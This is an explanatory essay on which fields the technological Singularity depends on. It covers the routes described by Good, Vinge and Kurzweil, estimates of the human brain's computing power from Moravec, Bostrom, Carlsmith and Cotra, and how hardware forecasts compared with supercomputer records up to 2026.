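# Which scientific and technological fields the Singularity depends on

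## What the Singularity is and which fields each route to it needs

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point past which greater-than-human intelligence would drive runaway technological progress and older expectations of human affairs would stop applying. The word comes from mathematics, where the function 1/x has a singularity at zero because 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, applied the word to technology in the 1950s, according to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present form, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to make it famous.

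Advocates of the Singularity usually say that processors, memory, brain science and software would have to advance first. Some add genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and brain–computer interfaces. A field is a prerequisite for a route to the Singularity if nobody can complete that route without progress in it. Which fields qualify depends partly on what the Singularity is, and advocates have defined it in different ways.

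### Good's argument

The mechanism behind most versions of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who set it out in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Vinge (1993) quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable than not that someone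 would build one in the twentieth century.

The date passed without such a machine, but Good's reasoning doesn't depend on a date. Its weak step is that he took for granted that gains would hold up from one generation to the next. A machine that can improve on its own design may not improve it by as much each time. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, the gains add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never passes 2, so the total improvement never exceeds twice the first. Later accounts add that the generations also speed up. Glenn Zorpette, in *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, described a cycle that once took years or decades shrinking to weeks or days.

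Good's argument names no scientific field. It assumes the first ultraintelligent machine has already been built, so it leaves open both what people need in order to build that machine and what has to keep improving afterwards. Researchers are now studying the second question. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe the classic feedback loop as one in software, where AI writes better software that makes AI more capable, and they argue that other parts of AI development could feed back in a similar way. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI systems can fully automate AI research, software progress alone could plausibly drive faster and faster advances even if hardware stopped improving. If so, processors have to be good enough to start the loop but need not improve after that.

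### Superhuman minds, or many technologies at once

Vinge considered the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the Singularity. He thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, and that such progress without superhuman minds would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that could run those experiments much faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals, and they might well create even more intelligent minds on a shorter timescale. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

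Kurzweil defines the Singularity more broadly. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes it as technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history, and he attributes it to "manifold intertwined technological revolutions" rather than to computation alone. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes a period in which the pace of change irreversibly transforms human life, from business models to death, and he expects people to merge with their machines. The principles he lists in that book include computing power, brain scanning, software models of the brain, and nanobots, which are robots a few millionths of a metre across that would work inside the body.

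These definitions produce different lists of prerequisites. On Vinge's, a field matters only so far as it helps to create a mind that outthinks people. Molecular manufacturing and the reversal of ageing might follow from the Singularity, but it could happen without either. On Kurzweil's, they are closer to being parts of the event, so a world with superhuman AI and unchanged human bodies would have only some of what he describes. Burkhardt's *The Trajectory to the “Technological Singularity”* uses a weaker definition, which places the Singularity at the moment when hardware and algorithms match or exceed the computational ability of the human brain and treats the runaway as a consequence. Vinge's definition is the most useful for working out what has to come first, because it separates the causes from the results.

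The writers also differ about pace. Vinge (2005), in notes for a conference talk, distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours. He cited Kurzweil's 2005 book as an example of the soft kind. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces a passage from three years later in which he describes a research group whose experiment succeeds and transforms the world within hours. Building a chip factory or scanning a brain can't be done that quickly, so a hard takeoff requires everything essential to be in place beforehand. In a soft takeoff, a lagging field could still catch up, perhaps with help from the machines.

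### Vinge's routes and scenarios

In 1993 Vinge named four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhuman;
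- biology might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

He wrote that AI, networks and interfaces all depend on better computer hardware, but did not say the same of biology. He based his forecast on hardware's steady improvement.

Vinge grouped the work on networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification, which means reaching superhuman intelligence by improving people with computers. He thought this was very likely much easier than building AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and improving a working mind should be easier than finding out what a mind is and then building one. He suggested that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. But scoring well on a test falls short of being able to design better minds, which Good's loop requires.

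Vinge (2008) extended the list to five scenarios in *Signs of the singularity*, an essay for IEEE Spectrum. Rough Type's *What we talk about when we talk about singularity* sets out all five in full. The AI, interface and biomedical scenarios carry over from 1993, though the biomedical one is now described as improving the neurological operation of the brain. Vinge split the old network route into the Internet and Digital Gaia scenarios. In the Internet scenario, humanity with its networks, computers and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the Digital Gaia scenario, the network of microprocessors embedded in everyday objects reaches that level, and people need not be part of it.

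Vinge's groupings of the routes changed over time. In his 2005 talk, he classed interface research and bioscience as two forms of intelligence amplification. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk to an AI conference, lists AI, intelligence amplification, networks plus humanity, and Digital Gaia. It has no separate entry for biology, and Vinge remarks that biological life, in this context, "doesn't have legs". He also describes the paths as concurrent and interacting, and considers their number one of the strongest arguments that the Singularity will happen, since so many different projects might lead to it.

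That argument is sound only if the routes can fail independently. Five independent routes with a one-in-five chance each would give about a two-in-three chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). If all five depended on one shared condition with a one-in-five chance, the total would stay at one in five. By Vinge's own account, his computer-based routes all depend on hardware. He had already described in 1993 how they could fail together: if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers suppose, hardware might level off before anyone could automate its design, and superhuman intelligence would never emerge. Having many routes therefore protects somewhat against a disappointment in, say, interface research, but much less against a stall in chip development.

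Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Vinge's lists don't give it a separate entry, but it differs enough from other AI to need one. The economist Robin Hanson divides it into three parts in a passage of the IEEE report quoted by Rough Type: a scan of a real brain that records the location and type of every part of every neuron, a set of models of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a computer to run the emulation.

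### Necessary, sufficient, or only faster

A field is necessary to a route if the route fails without it, and sufficient if progress in that field alone would complete the route. Many fields are neither, and only make the route faster or less expensive.

Computing power is the standard example of the difference between a necessary and a sufficient condition. Kurzweil calls the required hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level machine intelligence. A computer with the raw capacity of a brain, or of a whole nation of brains, would not automatically have human abilities. It would also need the right organisation and content, which he calls the software of intelligence. In 2005 he described brain size and computer capacity as factors that enable intelligence but do not determine it by themselves.

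Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, offers evidence that computing power is necessary but not sufficient. To show that it is necessary, he points to the stagnation of AI in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers used machines whose power he compares to an insect's. He argues that no program could have succeeded on them. To show that it is not sufficient, he points to whales and dolphins, which have much larger cortices than humans but lack human-level abstract thought and language. Neither argument is conclusive. AI in those decades also lacked good learning methods, so its stagnation doesn't show which shortage was to blame. And Bostrom himself says the difference between human and dolphin cortices might be as slight as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, though that would still be a difference in something other than size.

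Brain-level speed is strictly necessary only for a mind that has to keep pace with people. Vinge acknowledged that someone might create a human-equivalent mind on hardware weaker than a brain by accepting that it would think slowly, but he considered this far-fetched. He expected self-aware machines to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, because writing the software would probably involve many false starts.

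Once a human-level machine exists, better hardware alone would be enough to produce something superhuman. Bostrom notes that even if software development stopped at that point, each doubling of processor speed would make the machine think twice as fast, and after a few doublings it would be a "weak superintelligence", with about the abilities of a human brain but far more speed. It is doubtful that this would be enough for the Singularity as Vinge described it. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand subjective years would arrive at any human insight, and he thought the important case was "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind as well as faster. Building such a mind would take advances in design, and so in software or brain science.

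### Routes against fields

Some routes need more of these fields than others. "Essential" means the route fails without the field, "helpful" means the field makes the route shorter or cheaper, and "not needed" means accounts of the route don't mention the field. The "not needed" ratings are less certain because they are inferred from that omission. The networks column combines Vinge's Internet and Digital Gaia scenarios.

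| Field | AI | Whole brain emulation | Interfaces | Biomedical | Networks | Sources for the marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Essential | Essential | Essential | Helpful | Essential | Vinge in 1993 on AI, interfaces and networks; Rough Type on emulation; Vinge in 2010 on biomedicine |
| Memory | Essential | Essential | Essential | Helpful | Essential | Bostrom on AI and emulation; Vinge in 2005 on interfaces and networks; Vinge in 2010 on biomedicine |
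| Brain science | Helpful | Essential | Helpful | Essential | Not needed | Bostrom on AI; Vinge in 1993 on interfaces; Rough Type on the others |
| Software | Essential | Essential | Essential | Helpful | Essential | Bostrom on AI; Burkhardt on emulation; Vinge in 1993 on interfaces and networks; Vinge in 2010 on biomedicine |
| Genetics | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Helpful | Not needed | Vinge in 1993 |
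| Nanotechnology | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful | Bostrom on AI and emulation; Kurzweil on interfaces and networks; Rough Type on biomedicine |
| Interfaces | Not needed | Not needed | Essential | Not needed | Helpful | Vinge in 1993 on networks; Rough Type on the others |

Memory is marked "essential" to interfaces and networks because Vinge, in his 2005 talk, counted memory capacity, along with speed and bandwidth, as part of what makes hardware effective. Computing is marked "helpful" to biomedicine because he observed in 2010 that computer-run models had taken over much of science. Genetics is marked only "helpful" on the biomedical route because Vinge refers to biological science in general, so a drug that raised intelligence would do as well as an altered gene.

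The routes differ most in how much they need brain science. Emulation depends on it because the aim is to copy one particular brain, so clever programming can't make up for a missing scan or a wrong model of a type of synapse. AI could be built without it, at least in principle. Bostrom describes several approaches to the software, and only the "bottom-up" one uses the brain's learning rules and initial structure. At the other extreme he puts CYC, a huge store of facts and rules of thumb that a team entered by hand for over a decade, though he doubted it would lead to superintelligence. Kurzweil considers reverse engineering the brain the most compelling scenario, but he also lists others, including training large neural networks until they can read and understand the world's literature.

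The two routes also need different things from neuroscience. Emulation requires measuring the brain at an enormous scale and, in Hanson's account, understanding neurons rather than thought. Brain-inspired AI requires the principles of how the brain works, but not most of the wiring. A decade of excellent brain mapping might therefore advance emulation a long way but do little for AI.

For brain-computer interfaces, detailed knowledge of the brain goes from helpful to essential as the connection gets faster. Vinge thought a slow link into the brain could work without precise targeting, because the user would learn to use it, but a fast link through the optic nerve would require knowledge of the fine-scale architecture of vision.

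No route to the Singularity requires nanotechnology, but it could speed up mind uploading. Bostrom says in a 2005 postscript that mature nanotechnology could enable uploading, and Kurzweil thinks nanobots inside the blood vessels are the most practical way to capture every important detail of a brain. Kurzweil also describes cutting a frozen brain into very thin slices and scanning each layer, which doesn't require nanobots.

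No field in the table is essential to every route, so no single field is strictly necessary for the Singularity. The biomedical route might in principle succeed without better computers, though Vinge came to doubt how far that route could go. Among the other routes, processors, memory and software are essential to all, and brain science is essential only to emulation.

Machine consciousness is not among the fields the Singularity needs, although Vinge's description of machines as "awake" might suggest otherwise. Good's loop requires only a machine that can design better machines, whether or not it feels anything. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which leaves open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. Vinge does cite two critics of machine minds, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John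 Searle, and grants that the Singularity might never come if they are right. But such an objection affects the prerequisites only if it limits what machines can do, since a machine that did everything without inner experience would still set off the intelligence explosion.

### Exponential growth and Moore's law

Nearly every forecast about these fields depends on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, rather than linear growth, in which it increases by the same amount. Kurzweil illustrates the difference with a pond whose lily pads double in number every few days. When the pads cover a little under 1 per cent of the water, the owner sees no danger and goes on holiday, but it takes only seven more doublings, a 128-fold increase, to cover the whole pond.

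If a quantity doubles every T years, then after t years it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T), so small changes in T make a great difference over time. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by about 1,000, doubling every eighteen months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32. This is also why forecasters who extrapolate from such doublings worry so little about exactly how much computing is needed. Kurzweil estimated that a hundredfold error in the computing required would shift his dates by only about six years, which is roughly right if computing power doubles annually. With a two-year doubling, the same error shifts them by thirteen years, and if the doubling stops before the required power is reached, the forecast fails.

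Kurzweil offers a simple model of why computing should grow like this. In it, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power, dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, knowledge accumulates faster and the growth rate itself rises, which he calls double exponential growth. Both results depend on the second assumption. If each advance in chip design takes more computation than the last, the rate at which knowledge accumulates rises more slowly than power, and growth is slower than exponential.

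Moore's law is the best-known example of exponential growth in technology, though people cite it in several forms, which Bostrom traces. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the density of circuits on a microchip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would now double every two years. Popular versions use processor speed and a doubling time of eighteen months. Density and speed had risen together for so long that the distinction hardly mattered, but Bostrom foresaw that they might diverge. He proposed restating the law as exponential growth in the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. This measure is called price-performance, and writers usually give it as operations per second per $1,000. They count different kinds of operation, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

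A field is on track when its measured progress has met a dated forecast made for it. Vinge used the phrase in 2010, when he judged hardware still "on track" with the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast because the largest computers had passed a million billion operations per second. A field can meet every forecast and still be insufficient for the Singularity, as Kurzweil says of hardware. The term doesn't apply to fields for which nobody published a dated forecast.

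A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits the whole process, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. Bostrom expected processor speed rather than memory to be the bottleneck in simulating a brain neuron by neuron, because he thought enough memory would almost certainly be no harder to build than a fast enough processor. His comparison depends on how many operations a brain performs each second, and published estimates of that number differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

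## How much computing the human brain does

The human brain is the only example of human-level intelligence that anyone can examine, so advocates of the Singularity measured computer hardware against it. If a computer performs as many operations per second as a brain and still can't think like one, the problem must be something other than speed.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998), like Bostrom, blamed much of AI's slow start on weak computers. He argued that AI programs had improved about as fast as the computers available to researchers. A vision program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) and a road with 100 MIPS. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. However, Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*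 that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists know fairly well what it does and engineers have written programs that do something similar. He reckoned that a human retina detects about a million edges and movements in each image and handles about ten images a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take:

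10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human retina's processing would take 1,000 MIPS, or 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Scaling by volume is open to doubt. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. With his 1998 counts of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, scaling by number would give only 10¹², a hundredth of the estimate from volume.

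Moravec checked his result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, or a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The two players were nearly equal, which fits Moravec's figure if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found this plausible, but the check adds little, because he had no independent measurement of that fraction and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

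Moravec's figure is equivalent to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does as a whole, without simulating each neuron.

### Counting the signals between neurons

Kurzweil instead counted what happens at synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another:

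10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He called these assumptions "conservatively high". Unlike Moravec, he counted the simple calculations of a neural network, which he thought suitable hardware could perform at least 100 times more cheaply than conventional calculations. Adjusted for cost, his estimate is equivalent to at most about 2 × 10¹⁴ conventional calculations per second, close to Moravec's figure.

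Bostrom assumed more connections and also counted the information in each signal:

10¹¹ neurons × 5 × 10³ synapses × 10² signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He gives this as 10¹⁷ operations per second. The last factor is questionable, since a bit is a unit of information and it isn't obvious that a five-bit signal takes five operations to process. Without that factor, the total is 5 × 10¹⁶.

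Bostrom's figure is for simulating every neuron individually. He treated it as an upper bound and Moravec's as a lower one, because the brain seems to be highly redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a program that computed a pool's output directly could skip most of that work. He expected the retina to be, if anything, less redundant than the cortex, since evolution has probably optimised a low-level task like edge detection more thoroughly than abstract thought.

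Bostrom and Kurzweil probably set the signalling rate too high. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, uses a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 signals per second, which gives 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals per second for the whole brain. On these figures, Bostrom's rate of 100 per second is at least 50 times too high, and Kurzweil's rate of 200 is at least 100 times too high.

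The lower figures assume that a short program can replace a thousand neurons, which requires knowing what those neurons do. Bostrom warned that if researchers can learn this only by first simulating a whole brain, the saving will come after human-level AI already exists. A project that can copy a brain but doesn't understand it would need closer to 10¹⁷ than to 10¹⁴.

### The 1992 workshop and later estimates

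Researchers already disagreed widely before any of these papers appeared. In August 1992 the supercomputer company Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reports that the participants generally agreed that minds can exist on non-biological hardware, but they argued over how powerful the brain is. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of it. The majority accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case hardware might fall short by a factor of as much as 10¹⁰. Moravec rates a 1990 supercomputer at a billion calculations per second. On that basis, the brain performs at most 10¹² calculations per second by the first minority's estimate and as many as 10¹⁹ by the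 second's.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing needed for whole brain emulation and got still higher figures. AI Impacts (2015), a group that researches AI forecasting, gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible. The dates in the table, taken from AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, are the pair's projections of the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing.

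| Level of detail | What the computer simulates | Operations per second | Date on the supercomputer trend | Date on the ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires and how strongly each connection passes on the signal | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | The electrical state of many small compartments within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
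| Metabolome | The concentrations of chemicals in each compartment as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

The figure for electrophysiology comes from 10¹⁵ compartments, with 1,000 operations for each compartment at each step and 10,000 steps per second.

These numbers are for emulating one particular brain, while Moravec's is for a machine that could do what people do by whatever means, so they don't contradict each other. Some estimates for Moravec's purpose are still low. AI Impacts quotes Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, who compared narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs. Drexler concluded that a computer with 10¹⁵ operations per second exceeds the basic functional capacity of the human brain. The highest estimate AI Impacts lists is 10²⁸, which comes from treating the protein tubes inside neurons as switches that flip every nanosecond. AI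 Impacts says some of the estimates it lists don't look credible.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, went through the evidence in more depth, also for Open Philanthropy, and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many floating-point operations per second, the usual measure for AI hardware, would be enough to match the brain's performance at its tasks, given the right software. He used four methods:

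- add up the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail, much as Kurzweil and Bostrom did;
- scale up from a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, as Moravec did;
- derive a ceiling from the brain's energy supply and the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information;
- infer computing capacity from how much information the brain moves around, which he treated only briefly.

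He gave the most weight to the first method, on which he found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He trusted the retina-based estimate less, because the rest of the brain may work differently and because recent neural-network models of retinal cells point to higher totals, though he considered those models weak evidence. Overall, he thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹.

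Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, and he acknowledges that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low estimates. His central figure is still the best available, because he checked several methods against each other and said how much he trusted each. By his estimate, hardware had reached the range by 2020, when a chip that cost about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ operations per second and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷.

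### Whether single neurons compute far more

Some biological evidence supports the minority at the 1992 workshop who thought single neurons were much more powerful. Whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs. Neurons also influence one another through chemicals that diffuse between cells, through direct electrical junctions and perhaps through the electric fields around them, and the brain's non-neuronal cells may take part in its computing. A simple count of synapses leaves out all of this. Bostrom calculated that a simulation with steps of one millisecond rather than ten would need ten times as much computing, but he left his estimate almost unchanged because he thought the other figures he used were too high.

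The amount of computing needed to simulate a neuron depends greatly on the model. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, the standard physical account of how a nerve cell produces its electrical pulses, takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. The Izhikevich model, a simplification derived from it, takes about 13 and produces a similar variety of firing patterns. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons in real time would therefore take about 10¹⁷ operations per second with the Hodgkin–Huxley model and about 10¹⁵ with the Izhikevich model. Neither figure includes the neurons' branches, and modelling those in compartments would multiply the number of operations by another thousand to ten thousand.

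Experiments can't yet show which neuron model is good enough. Neuroscientists can't record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once, so they don't know exactly what response a model has to reproduce. Carlsmith found that experts' answers depended on where they placed the burden of proof. Some started from simple models that had worked and wanted a reason to add detail, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and wanted proof that any of it could be left out.

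The second group sets too high a requirement for AI, because a machine can do a task without copying how the brain does it, as a pocket calculator does when it multiplies. The complexity of neurons matters much more for emulation, where a missing detail might change the person. The energy limit also makes the extreme versions of the objection unlikely, though Carlsmith doesn't consider that argument conclusive. The 1992 minority's figure of about 10¹⁹ remains possible, but he thinks it more likely than not that a ten-thousandth of that would be enough.

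Advocates' second answer is Kurzweil's point that an error in the estimate hardly changes the date. Bostrom calculates that a tenfold increase in the requirement would add only three to five years, but each further factor of ten adds the same delay again. If computing doubles every twelve to eighteen months, as Bostrom assumed, Carlsmith's range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans 13 to 20 years, and ten orders of magnitude would take 33 to 50 years. Sandberg and Bostrom's own dates for their highest level of detail are 25 years later than for their lowest on one trend, and 45 years later on the other. The answer settles the disagreement between Kurzweil and Bostrom, but not the doubt about single neurons.

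### Running a brain and training one

All of these estimates are of the computing needed to run an existing mind. AI developers also have to train their systems, which means running them on many examples and adjusting them. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognises images. It uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

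Moravec anticipated this difference. He expected factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, to do the learning, and the manufacturer to copy the results into any number of machines. But his forecast of human-level hardware in the 2020s was based on the price of the robot's own computer, not on how much computing the factory would need.

Cotra compared training with a human upbringing. She assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to go from birth to peak productivity:

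10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

As of September 2025, the largest estimate that the research institute Epoch AI had published for a single training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 500 times Cotra's figure for a lifetime, or about 16,000 years of computing by one brain. The training run would exceed a lifetime of computing unless the brain performs at least 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is five times the top of Carlsmith's range.

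The extra computing doesn't mean that the system learned 500 times as much as a person, because current methods need far more examples than people do. Cotra calculates that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Thanks to evolution, children may also start with a great deal that a computer has to learn from nothing, such as a feel for faces, objects and the structure of language.

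Brain-equivalence therefore has more than one threshold. In 2020, hardware already covered the speeds that Carlsmith considered most plausible for running a human-level mind, but no AI system had anything like a person's range of abilities. Brain-level speed is roughly what might be enough to run such a system once someone has it, but finding the system can take much more computing.

### Biological anchors

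Cotra's report uses the comparison most fully. She estimated how much computing it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a "transformative" model, one powerful enough to raise the growth of the world economy from about 3 per cent a year to about 30 per cent. Epoch AI says her framework treats computing as a key bottleneck to AI progress. She based her estimates on several biological quantities, which she called anchors, and gave each resulting hypothesis a probability.

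The lifetime anchor gives the lowest estimate. Because machines learn less efficiently than children, Cotra multiplied the 10²⁴ operations of a human lifetime by about 1,000, which gives a median of 10²⁷ operations. She gave this hypothesis a probability of only 5 per cent. She argued that if it were right, a company could probably have trained such a model already, or could do so for $30 million to $1 billion, and would have had a strong incentive to try.

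The highest anchor is the total computing done by animals over the whole of evolution. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm, or 10⁴ operations per second. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that adds up to 10⁴¹ operations. She estimated about a 90 per cent chance that this much or less would be enough.

Most of her probability went to hypotheses in between, which start from the brain's speed and use what researchers have measured about the training of neural networks. For these she used the formula:

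training operations = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than natural ones. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and she expected about 3 × 10¹⁴ of them. K and α describe how the number of training examples has to grow with the number of parameters, with α at about 0.8. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience the model needs for each useful example. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost immediately, but a model learning to run a long project may have to wait months for feedback.

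Cotra was most uncertain about H, which she thought could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. Her median estimate rose from about 10³¹ operations for short horizons to about 10³⁸ for long ones. She gave short horizons a probability of 20 per cent and divided about 45 per cent between medium and long ones. She gave another 10 per cent to a variant in which the model has only about 750 million parameters, as many as the human genome has bytes.

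In this framework, a mistake about the brain's speed matters more than Bostrom and Kurzweil allowed. If the brain is faster, the model needs more operations per second and more parameters, and a model with more parameters needs more training examples. Cotra calculates that making the model ten times faster raises the computing needed to train it about a hundredfold. At the doubling times Bostrom used, a tenfold underestimate of the brain's speed would therefore mean a delay of six to ten years rather than three to five.

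The *Cold Takes* blog post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends this approach while agreeing with most of the criticisms of it. It is fair to expect bounds from the approach, and developers have since tested the lower one. The training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations came within a factor of two of Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor and used better methods than those of 2020, but no AI system has yet raised world growth to anything like 30 per cent. This makes the lifetime anchor less likely but doesn't refute it, because economic effects can lag years behind a technology. The upper bound of 10⁴¹ operations is more than a hundred trillion times what that run used, which is too distant to help with dates.

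## Whether processors improved as forecast

Forecasters predicted when hardware would reach human level by estimating the brain's speed and extending the trend in computer speed until it matched that estimate. Their forecasts for the fastest supercomputers mostly came true on time. Their forecasts for how much computing speed $1,000 would buy did worse, and whether those came true depends on which operations one counts.

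| Forecaster | Machine | Operations per second | Date forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Largest supercomputers | 10¹⁴ | About 2008 | Met in 2005 |
| Bostrom | Fastest supercomputer | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | Met in 2005 |
| Bostrom | Fastest supercomputer | 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | Met in 2018 |
| Kurzweil | Supercomputers | 2 × 10¹⁶ | By 2010 | Met in 2013 |
| Moravec | Computer costing $1,000 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | Met by 2025, if a graphics card counts |
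| Kurzweil | Computer costing $1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Around 2020 or 2023 | Not met by late 2026 |

Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives two dates for the $1,000 machine, around 2023 in its mathematical model and by around 2020 in its discussion of personal computers. He repeated the 2020 date in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008).

### Supercomputers

Supercomputers are usually tested with Linpack, a program that solves a large system of equations using 64-bit numbers. The TOP500 project ranks the fastest machines by their Linpack scores twice a year. Its *Highlights* (2005) put IBM's Blue Gene/L at 1.37 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in June 2005, near the early end of the period in which Bostrom expected computers to reach his lower estimate of the brain's computing power. TOP500's *June 2018* (2018) put Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, at 1.22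 × 10¹⁷, above his upper estimate. Bostrom had started from a record of 1.5 × 10¹² in December 1997 and assumed that speed would double every 12 to 18 months. The record speed doubled about every 15 months between then and June 2018.

Kurzweil was too optimistic about supercomputers. No machine exceeded 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on Linpack until China's Tianhe-2 in 2013, three years later than he forecast. Some of his optimism came from IBM's plans. He cited a projection that Blue Gene would perform 10¹⁵ operations per second by 2005, and Bostrom cited a similar plan in a 2000 postscript. By October 2005, Blue Gene/L had reached only 2.6 × 10¹⁴. IBM's Roadrunner became the first machine to exceed 10¹⁵ in June 2008, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*.

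The record has grown much more slowly since 2022. In June of that year Oak Ridge's Frontier became the first machine past 10¹⁸, reaching 1.10 × 10¹⁸ according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022). LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, moved into first place in June 2026 with 2.20 × 10¹⁸, so the record took four years to double. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the top ten did not change between June and November 2026 and that only 27 of the 500 machines were new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993.

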